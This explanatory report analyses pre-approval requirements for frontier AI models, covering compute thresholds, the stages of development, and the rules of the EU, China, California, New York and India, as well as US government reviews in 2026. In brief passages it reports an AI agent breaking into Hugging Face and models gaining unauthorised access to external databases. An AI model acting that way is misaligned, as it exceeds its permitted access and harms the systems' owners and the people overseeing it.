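# Pre-approval requirements for training and releasing frontier AI models

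## The points at which a developer could need permission

A pre-approval requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority has agreed to it. Aircraft makers and drug companies have long worked under such rules. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes extending them to AI, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on test evidence. In AI, the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when a company builds them. One question is whether a developer may start training or releasing such a model before a safety review of its dangerous capabilities and safeguards is finished. The other is whether permission granted afterwards can make an early start lawful.

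Pre-approval requirements for training and for release both depend on what counts as starting. A model takes months to build and reaches its users in steps. At each step, the developer learns something about the model and usually becomes less able to reverse course. The hypothetical model Alder illustrates where these steps occur.

### Planning and the compute estimate

Alder begins as a plan and a budget. Its developer gathers data, runs small experiments and settles on a design with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Alder doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it, and the developer can still cancel, losing only the time and money already spent. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing most risk management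 at this stage, partly because strong containment takes a long time to set up and partly because there is no pressing release deadline yet.

The developer can already calculate how much computation the training run, the process that produces the weights, will consume. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For Alder that gives

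6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The same multiplication reproduces a worked example from European Commission guidance, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens come to 7.5 × 10^22. The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that the shortcut gives nearly the same result as a fuller count for models of this kind.

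*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, uses a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the run achieves. Suppose Alder's developer books 50,000 chips with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second each and expects to use 40% of it. The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and needs about 35 days to finish the run. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates, such as the company renting out the data centre, could make roughly this calculation without seeing the model.

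These calculations matter legally because some duties apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. Two common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Alder's training compute is 12 times the lower threshold and 1.2 times the higher one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than Alder, and that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier.

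A developer therefore knows before training whether it will cross the threshold, because the inputs to the formula are its own design choices. It also has to pay for the computing, so it would estimate how much it needs before committing the money. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, which would make Alder's about $84 million at that year's prices.

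When a model is near the threshold, how its training compute is counted can decide whether the developer needs permission. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. By their count, a model planned at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would stay under 10^26, but an extra 14% would put it over. Their advice is also dated, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two passes of prediction and one full training step for each token the model writes in this phase, or roughly 10 operations per parameter instead of 6. *Thomson* also counts the chips that run a second model to grade the answers.

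Even a careful count of training compute measures danger only indirectly. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not on its own determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that earlier researchers identified for getting around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers instead of during training.

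### What training reveals

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest part of the run. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a model starts by producing random outputs, and exposure to very large amounts of data turns it into a "base model" with general knowledge. Throughout pre-training, Alder's developer tracks the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls fairly predictably as scale increases, so the developer could use small experiments to forecast Alder's final loss with some confidence.

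It is much harder to predict what Alder will be able to do at that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, provided the pre-training data stay the same, but adds that those capabilities can be hard to know in advance. OpenAI had tracked its models' loss on a fixed test set for years without being able to tell which abilities would appear at which value. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

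Testers can get direct evidence of dangerous abilities during a training run by testing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves as training proceeds. A low score on an early checkpoint gives little reassurance, because further training can draw out abilities that the raw model does not show. Heim and Koessler recommend that testers apply such training themselves before judging the model.

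A developer can reverse training up to a point by stopping the run, returning to an earlier checkpoint or deleting everything. But the model is worth stealing from its first capable checkpoint. *Certified Safe* notes that a model's weights are effectively a computer file, and that anyone who obtains the file is in the same position as the company that paid to train the model. For this reason, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, calls training much less reversible than use. A company can end the risks of use by no longer using the model, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist, and deleting them helps only if nobody has taken a copy.

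After pre-training, Alder goes through fine-tuning on specialised data and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these stages can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work after pre-training. So the developer now learns what Alder can do in close to its final form, with and without its safeguards. The developer can also discard a bad version and go back to the base model, so mistakes here are easier to undo than at many other steps.

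### From internal use to published weights

The next point is internal deployment, when the developer uses Alder inside the company. Staff give it real work, often using it as an agent that writes code and runs experiments with access to company systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that models used internally differ from public ones in configuration, access and the stakes of their tasks, and that outsiders do not see this. The developer learns how Alder behaves over long tasks in a real setting. It can switch the model off at any time, though it may then have to check whatever the model has already changed.

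Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described this step in its April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities, so the company held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, for the first time, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. An early version went into internal use on 24 February. Testing also showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

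Limited access of that kind would be Alder's first release, since release means giving anyone outside the developer access to a model. The partners try things that the developer's staff did not think of, and the developer can watch what they do and withdraw any partner's access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats gradual, gated and hosted release as separate strategies that may suit different levels of risk. A developer can also combine strategies. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model, one with safeguards for general use and the other for a few trusted partners.

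With a public hosted release, anyone may use Alder while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Many different users will bring out behaviour that the tests did not cover, and the developer may also change its own assessment of the risk. During 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its August Risk Report attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. After release, the developer can still add filters, retrain the model or shut down the service, though a shutdown does not recall answers that people have already received. Anthropic's two models went offline on 12 June 2026 after an American export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The controls were lifted on 30 June, according to a company statement listed in *Memory Scarcity, Open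 Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

If Alder's developer finally publishes the weights for download, it gives up these controls for good. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer can no longer see who uses Alder or for what, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Users can also change the model after it has been reviewed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how they fine-tune the tested model, strip its safeguards, compress it, merge it with other models or build agents around it, then upload the results for others to alter again. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that size offers some protection, because few malicious actors have the hardware and skill to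 run or retrain the largest models.

### The forms a requirement can take

A rule could apply at any of these points, and its requirements could vary widely. The table lists these requirements from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What it demands | When Alder's developer may proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Nothing in law; the developer tests the model, or invites others to, under its own policy | Whenever it chooses |
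| Notification duty | The developer must tell the authority, which need not agree | As soon as it has given notice |
| Duty to be tested | The developer must submit the model to specified tests | After the tests, whatever they find |
| Standstill period | The developer must give notice and then wait for a fixed time | When the time runs out, for example after 30 days |
| Prior approval of each model | The developer must obtain a yes for this particular model | On the day of the yes, which may never come |
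| Licence for the company | The company must hold a licence to do this kind of work at all | Only while it holds the licence |

The ranking is rough. A standstill period does little unless the authority can use the time to demand changes or go to court. A company licence has the widest reach, because a company that loses it must halt all its projects at once. But unless the licence also requires approval for each model, a licensed company might release one that no official has examined.

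A duty to be tested is easy to confuse with a duty to pass. Suppose an outside laboratory runs 100 trials on Alder, and in 30 of them the model gives a novice real help towards making a dangerous pathogen. Under a duty to be tested, the developer has complied once the laboratory finishes, and it may release Alder whatever the result. Under a duty to pass, the rule also sets a limit, say 2 trials in 100, and the developer may not release Alder until better safeguards bring the figure down to that limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible move from one to the other, in which companies first share their test results with a regulator. The regulator later decides whether to authorise deployment, and can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. A duty to pass requires an agreed pass mark, and *Certified Safe* lists writing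 one among the main obstacles to its own scheme.

The stage at which a developer needs permission limits what an authority can test. Before training there are no weights to examine, so the authority can judge only the plan, the expected compute, the forecasts and the security of the developer's buildings and networks. It can apply a pass mark for capabilities only once there is a checkpoint to measure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separates a licence to deploy from a licence to develop, and suggests the second as a possible addition because a model could be stolen or leaked before deployment. *Certified Safe* would require approval before training and again before deployment, though it allows that a first version of the regime might require only the second approval. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal falls between these two points. Developers would agree on how to evaluate the most capable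 new models, and would have a tested argument for each one's safety ready by the time anyone first uses it, inside or outside the company.

### Three meanings of retroactive authorisation

People use "retroactive authorisation" for three arrangements that have little in common beyond their awkward timing.

If Alder's developer finishes training in March and a law requiring permission to train takes effect in August, the law may include a transitional exemption, which either leaves out existing models or gives their developers another year to comply. The developer broke no rule by training in March, so the exemption does not excuse a violation.

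An authority could also grant provisional permission. Once the law is in force and a developer has applied, the full decision might take six months. In the meantime, the authority could let the developer begin a limited part of the work, such as the first tenth of the training run, or the whole run on condition that nobody uses the result. The developer needs this permission before starting the work it covers. If the authority then rejects the full application, the developer must stop and cannot recover what it spent.

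The third is later approval of a breach, which is the only case of retroactive authorisation in the strict sense. The law required permission, Alder's developer trained the model without it, and the authority later grants permission that treats the earlier training as lawful. An authority could instead approve Alder only from the date of its decision. The developer could then continue with the model, but the months of earlier training would remain a breach, for which it could face a fine or another penalty.

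## What the European Union, China and American states require

Few laws make developers wait before training or releasing a frontier model. In the European Union, California and New York, a company may do both without official approval if it files the required documents and follows its own safety plan. China comes closest to requiring prior approval, but its rule covers the opening of generative AI services to the public, not model training.

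### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for models on the makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission can change this threshold through a form of secondary legislation called a delegated act, without reopening the Act.

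The EU may need to raise its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would carry these duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

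Alder passes it early. The cluster described above performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it reaches the threshold after

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds,

or a little under three days into a run of about 35. The law doesn't let the developer wait for that moment. *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, confirms that the developer can learn this before training ends.

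Suppose Alder's developer settles the design on 1 March and starts training on 5 March. It must notify the European Commission by 15 March. Training between 5 and 15 March is lawful even if the developer has not yet given notice.

Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply either. The developer may argue in its notice that Alder, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, Alder stays in the class and the developer owes the additional duties, but the training run can continue. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission may classify the model on its own initiative. In practice, a developer under the AI Act can carry on if the authority does nothing, whereas a prior-approval rule would make it wait.

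The same EU law does require checks on "high-risk" AI systems before they go on the market. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on how it is used. The maker must complete a conformity assessment, which for some systems an outside body has to carry out. Amendments in 2026 delayed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The frontier model duties kept their original timetable.

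Lawyers can still disagree about how far the Act reaches into development. Article 2(8), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research's *Internal deployment* concludes that pre-training and post-training fall outside the Act, though a case can be made that internal deployment falls within it. The Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, date a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. Its account of its enforcement powers states that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company that waited until release to notify the Commission would therefore be taking a real legal risk, but it would not need permission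 to train under either reading.

### The Model Report and the decision to release

The Act obliges makers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks. The voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to do so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed when enforcement was about to begin. A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

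A signatory first writes a Framework, a document that sets out how it will measure risks and what safeguards it will add as those risks grow. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. If Alder's developer gives notice on 15 March and plans to release in August, its deadline is 12 April. The signatory sends a copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, within five business days of confirmation.

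The AI Office makes no decision during those two weeks before release, so they are not a standstill period. The Framework describes the company's general method, and a developer with earlier models may have had one for years. Alder's test results come in a separate document, the Model Report.

The developer must carry out a full risk assessment before release. The developer defines measurable tiers of risk, mostly based on what the model can do, and decides with a safety margin whether Alder's risks are acceptable. Under the Code, it may continue developing, selling or using Alder only if they are. This commitment covers training as well as release, but the developer writes the criteria, applies them and makes the decision.

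The developer then has to justify that decision to the AI Office in the Model Report. The report gives officials enough detail to question the decision, including the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The timing limits what the official could do about it, because the report isn't due until the model goes on the market. A developer can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim version containing the main justification. Alder could open to the public on a Monday, and the full report could follow three weeks later.

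The developer must then update the report at least every six months while Alder remains among its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. It must also report any involvement of the model in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights, within five.

### What the Commission can do after release

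The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to help and demand access, including to source code. The Commission's strongest power, under Article 93, is to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

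Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same ceiling applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its other duties under the Act, so a missed notification could also lead to a fine. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

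The wording of Article 93 might allow the Commission to act before a launch it already knows about, since restricting a model's availability doesn't have to mean taking it off sale. But the Commission would have to show that the measure was necessary and appropriate. Under an approval rule, the developer would instead have to show that the release was safe.

So far, the AI Office has enforced the rules mainly by asking companies questions. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that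 had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. It is not yet clear whether it would use the power against a major American developer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

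### China's filing, which works as an approval

China regulates AI services more than the models behind them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Officials interpret this phrase broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

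The written rules require the company only to file. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 incorporates, allow it to file within ten working days after the service starts and give the authorities 30 working days to register a complete application. In practice, however, a company is expected to have official clearance before it opens a major chatbot to the public. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but restricted it largely to invited users until 31 August, when it and several competitors opened their services with official clearance.

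The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the process through its provincial offices. The company assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and submits the results. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model, and the national office then decides whether to register the service. In practice, the wait can be much longer than 30 working days. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that one company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and needed months to pass.

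Unlike the EU, China has an explicit pass mark. A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets it out, though a national standard has since replaced that document. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a further test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

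If Alder gave 120 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, it would therefore fail, and its developer would have to retrain it or filter its outputs and try again. This is a duty to pass, as described earlier. The 31 risks tested are mostly about content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. A high score therefore gives little information about whether a model can find unknown software flaws or help someone build a weapon.

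The number of filings also suggests that registration is more a routine procedure than a rare permission. The regulator had counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies that build a product on an already registered model can use a simpler local registration.

The Measures leave the earlier stages largely unregulated. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company can train Alder, use it internally or sell it only abroad without going through this review. The rules on training data do apply to development, because a public service must be built on lawfully obtained data and the company has to check samples of it. Officials examine this when the company files, after training is over. The Measures do not mention publishing weights, and because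 they focus on services, it is doubtful that uploading weights for download would need clearance.

Article 21 applies the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws to services that break the rules. Where those laws set no penalty, officials may issue a warning and order corrections. They may suspend the service if the company refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

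### California's disclosure law

The United States has no federal legislation on frontier AI, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and states have written the main statutes. California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

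A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes summaries of those assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them, but no official has to read the report before the release. The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025) describes how lawmakers took these internal assessments out of the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

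SB 53 makes a developer's own policy enforceable, so a vaguer policy creates a weaker duty. In the earlier test, Alder gave a novice real help towards a dangerous pathogen in 30 out of 100 trials. If the developer's framework ruled out release above 2 in 100, releasing Alder would violate SB 53. If the framework said only that the company would weigh such results carefully, the developer could probably release Alder lawfully, as long as it had done the weighing and described it truthfully.

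SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is little more than 1% of the roughly $84 million Alder's computing would cost. The law gives no official the power to block a release or recall a model.

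Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examined the law a year after it passed, in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They say the law relies on companies to design and disclose their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. Its purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, because legislating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting too long could leave people exposed.

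Their November findings suggest that the checking still needs improvement. California needs more evaluators and assessors, sufficient reporting by developers about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Basic questions about implementation also remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. Meanwhile, the risks have become less hypothetical, as models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

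Singer, Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless consider SB 53 a critical first step. They wrote to guide its implementation, so their conclusions are more about what California has to build than how much risk the law has removed. Some are also close to the subject, since one now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. The group expects many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment. If so, the methods California develops to check disclosures could later support an approval rule, although SB 53 doesn't contain one.

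Keeping the law current is a harder problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a state agency can recommend new definitions to the legislature each year but cannot adopt them itself. The advocacy group thinks California can probably pass such updates when needed, but that Congress could take years. Because training compute grows so fast, that delay would matter for a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations.

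### New York's abandoned bar on release

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

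This rule barred certain releases but created no approval procedure. Alder's developer would have judged the risk itself and released the model if it thought the risk reasonable. The attorney general could then have sued, arguing that the judgement was wrong. The 30-in-100 pathogen result would have been strong evidence in such a case, whatever the company's own framework permitted. The drawback for developers was that they could not be sure in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable.

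Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". A bill to rewrite the Act followed on 6 January 2026, according to an update to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March. The amendments removed the bar on release and replaced most of the original Act with duties modelled on California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final Act lacks the third-party audits in earlier drafts and carries lower fines than the original proposal.

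The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, as in California. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, they must also file disclosures with the state and pay assessments that fund its oversight. The filings identify frontier developers to the state but do not require it to evaluate their models. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

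New York kept a rulemaking power that could matter more with time. A new office within its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so the state can add detail without passing another statute. SB 53 makes this harder in California. The office's power doesn't extend to requiring prior approval, which would probably need new legislation.

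### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly went further than any of these American laws. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms that anyone making an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model available to Indian users must first get the government's explicit permission and label the model as possibly unreliable. The advisory followed a political dispute over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

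The ministry had set no pass mark and no application procedure, and the legal force of an advisory was doubtful. Start-ups and investors objected at once. Within days a minister explained that the requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups, which the text had not made clear. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one, which kept the labelling requirement but dropped the permission requirement. The episode is weak evidence about approval rules, because the government withdrew this one before anyone could see how it worked. It does show that an authority can do little with a permission requirement until it has decided what applicants must prove.

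### The rules compared

The table gives the position in late 2026, with New York's column showing the law that takes effect in January 2027.

| | European Union | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May training start without permission? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May the developer release without permission? | Yes, after its own risk assessment | In practice no, for a service open to the mainland public | Yes, if it publishes its report and follows its framework | Yes, under duties close to California's |
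| What must it file, and when? | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will; under the Code, a Model Report by market placement | Security assessment and algorithm filing, in practice before the service opens | Public report by release; regular confidential summaries on internal use; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Disclosures to the state; published framework and reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
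| Who can stop a model afterwards? | The Commission, which can request restriction, withdrawal or recall and fine a refusal | The authorities, which can suspend the service | Nobody under SB 53; the attorney general can seek penalties | No recall procedure; the state enforces the duties through penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

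## How the United States government reviewed models in 2026

In 2026, no federal statute required developers to submit frontier models for review. Federal officials still tested models before release, pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to limit who could use their models, and in June imposed a licence requirement that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. Only the licence requirement was legally binding, and lawyers doubt that the government had the power to impose it.

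### Testing by agreement

Developers' usual government contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MeriTalk, its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

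The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

This is voluntary review, the weakest of the forms described earlier. A developer that gets a bad result may fix the model, but the agreements neither require it to wait nor give CAISI a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

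The White House also took an interest in who could use the strongest models. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. It then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120. The White House opposed the plan on security grounds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials also reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added organisations without hindering the government's own use of the model.

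That second concern has little to do with safety, and a regulator bound by published safety criteria would struggle to refuse an application because of it. But the White House was not deciding an application, and it had no formal say over Anthropic's partners. Anthropic still had reason to avoid another dispute, because it was already in court with the government over a separate supply-chain matter.

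By early May, officials were discussing a more regular process. Some wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order President Trump signed a month later is close to that idea.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending government computer systems. Section 3, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review.

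Section 3(a) calls for a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

This threshold differs from the compute thresholds in Europe and California in two ways. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so Alder's result in the pathogen trials would not bring it under the order. Because the threshold is a secret test score, Alder's developer also couldn't work out from its training plan whether the model would qualify. Section 3(b)(i) partly makes up for this by letting developers ask the government about a model still under development.

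Under the review process in Section 3(b)(ii), developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

The 30-day period in the order ends when partners get access to the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Suppose Alder's developer plans to give the model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's 30 days would run from 1 September to 1 October. The order does not provide for further review during October, although officials could hear from the partners about any problems.

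Thirty days is also the maximum length of a review. A five-day review would comply with the order, as would no review, because the framework is voluntary. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, provides for no decision at the end of the review, and does not forbid the developer to release the model early. It therefore creates neither a prior-approval rule nor a standstill period.

Under section 3(b)(iii), developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The government's role in that choice could matter more in practice than the testing, because it lets officials influence which companies get a model first, even though they cannot block its release.

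Section 3(c) is the clause the administration cites most often. It provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Because the clause covers "developing" models, section 3 can't support a permission requirement for training either.

But section 3(c) only limits how officials may read section 3. It does not prohibit licensing under another law, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they made the voluntary review compulsory in practice.

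### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has lighter safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with April's Mythos Preview model.

The US government had seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

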